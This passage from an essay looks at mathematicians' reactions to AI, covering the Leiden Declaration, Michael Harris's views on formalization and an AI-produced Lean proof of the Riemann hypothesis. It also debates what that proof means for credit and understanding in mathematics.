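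The Leiden Declaration asks companies to respect the "freedom of conscience" of employees and collaborators who want to speak about corporate policies. It also describes a slower kind of pressure, in which researchers may come to choose questions that AI can handle over questions that experts would have judged deeper. Hiring committees and funders may then start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. University budgets are tight, so mathematicians negotiate with rich companies from a weak position. In his post on *Empire of AI*, Harris cited a White House proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget for mathematics and the physical sciences by 66.8 percent, and he expected the cut to lead more graduates to take jobs in the technology industry.

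There is some sign of this. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post on an internet forum, reports that senior researchers are leaving for AI laboratories and that others fear their life's work no longer matters. But this is one person's impression, and the researchers who leave may simply find the work there more exciting. The Declaration itself grants that industry has offered some mathematicians stimulating opportunities as well as money.

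Harris also cites the list of signatories as evidence. At the end of July 2026 nobody had signed as an employee of Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic, and he infers that the industry is hostile to the Declaration. This inference is weak because staff may avoid signing public statements for many reasons, and because several people from AxiomMath and one from Harmonic did sign, even though both companies work entirely on automated mathematics.

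An essay in a mathematics newsletter, also called *The Leiden Declaration*, makes a different complaint. Its author admires the Declaration's account of mathematical values but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the profession's culture than those values. For example, the Declaration insists on peer-reviewed journals. Mathematicians value correctness, and journals are one way of getting it, but if a computer can check a proof overnight, defenders of journals have to explain what other purpose they serve.

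### After the Riemann proof

In 2022 Harris told users of Lean that formalization was of marginal interest to mathematicians and likely to remain so. Even if journals one day required it, he wrote, it would matter no more to the content of mathematics than the requirement to typeset papers in LaTeX. But he added that "all bets are off" if enormous resources from the technology industry "alter the mathematical population", which he thought might happen.

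Harris's June 2026 Boston Review essay described a common nightmare among mathematicians, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis a million lines long. The actual proof came five months later and had 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed it the next day. Claude had also drafted a prose version, which was 250,000 pages long. Alpöge considered it "slop" and, according to Cutts (2026) in *AI is turning math into a science*, thought it would be wrong to dump it on his colleagues.

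Harris's comparison with LaTeX has therefore failed. A paper typeset in LaTeX exists in the author's head first, whereas this proof is usable only as Lean code. He may still be right about the number of people involved. According to his essay, the Lean community has 437 members, and more than seven times as many mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration. Most mathematicians still don't do formalization, although it has become central to the most famous result in the subject.

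Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but they have not yet explained why it is true, so the proof may not be good mathematics in Harris's sense. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading champion of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and understand. By that definition Claude has not proved the hypothesis, but the definition is too strict. Many papers begin by assuming the hypothesis, and their results now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why.

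David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found an AI company, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that he once announced his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger colleague would, but came to see that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. The same could happen on a much larger scale if AI systems get the credit for being first and people are left with the slow work of understanding. Terence Tao has proposed that mathematicians give less credit for proving a result first and more for explaining it, checking it and finding, in words quoted by McBurnett, "its right proof rather than its first proof".

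That would be a decision about what to reward, and Harris is right that no theorem can settle it. Braverman (2026) takes a similar view in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, arguing that the question "What will happen to mathematics?" casts mathematicians as spectators. Harris has considered one such decision himself, stipulating that nobody may formalize his future papers, though he knows he could not enforce it. When he mentioned the idea to Thomas Hales, who spent eleven years formalizing his own proof about the best way to stack spheres, Hales called it irresponsible because of the damage software errors can do. Harris considers that danger remote compared with the military uses he expects.
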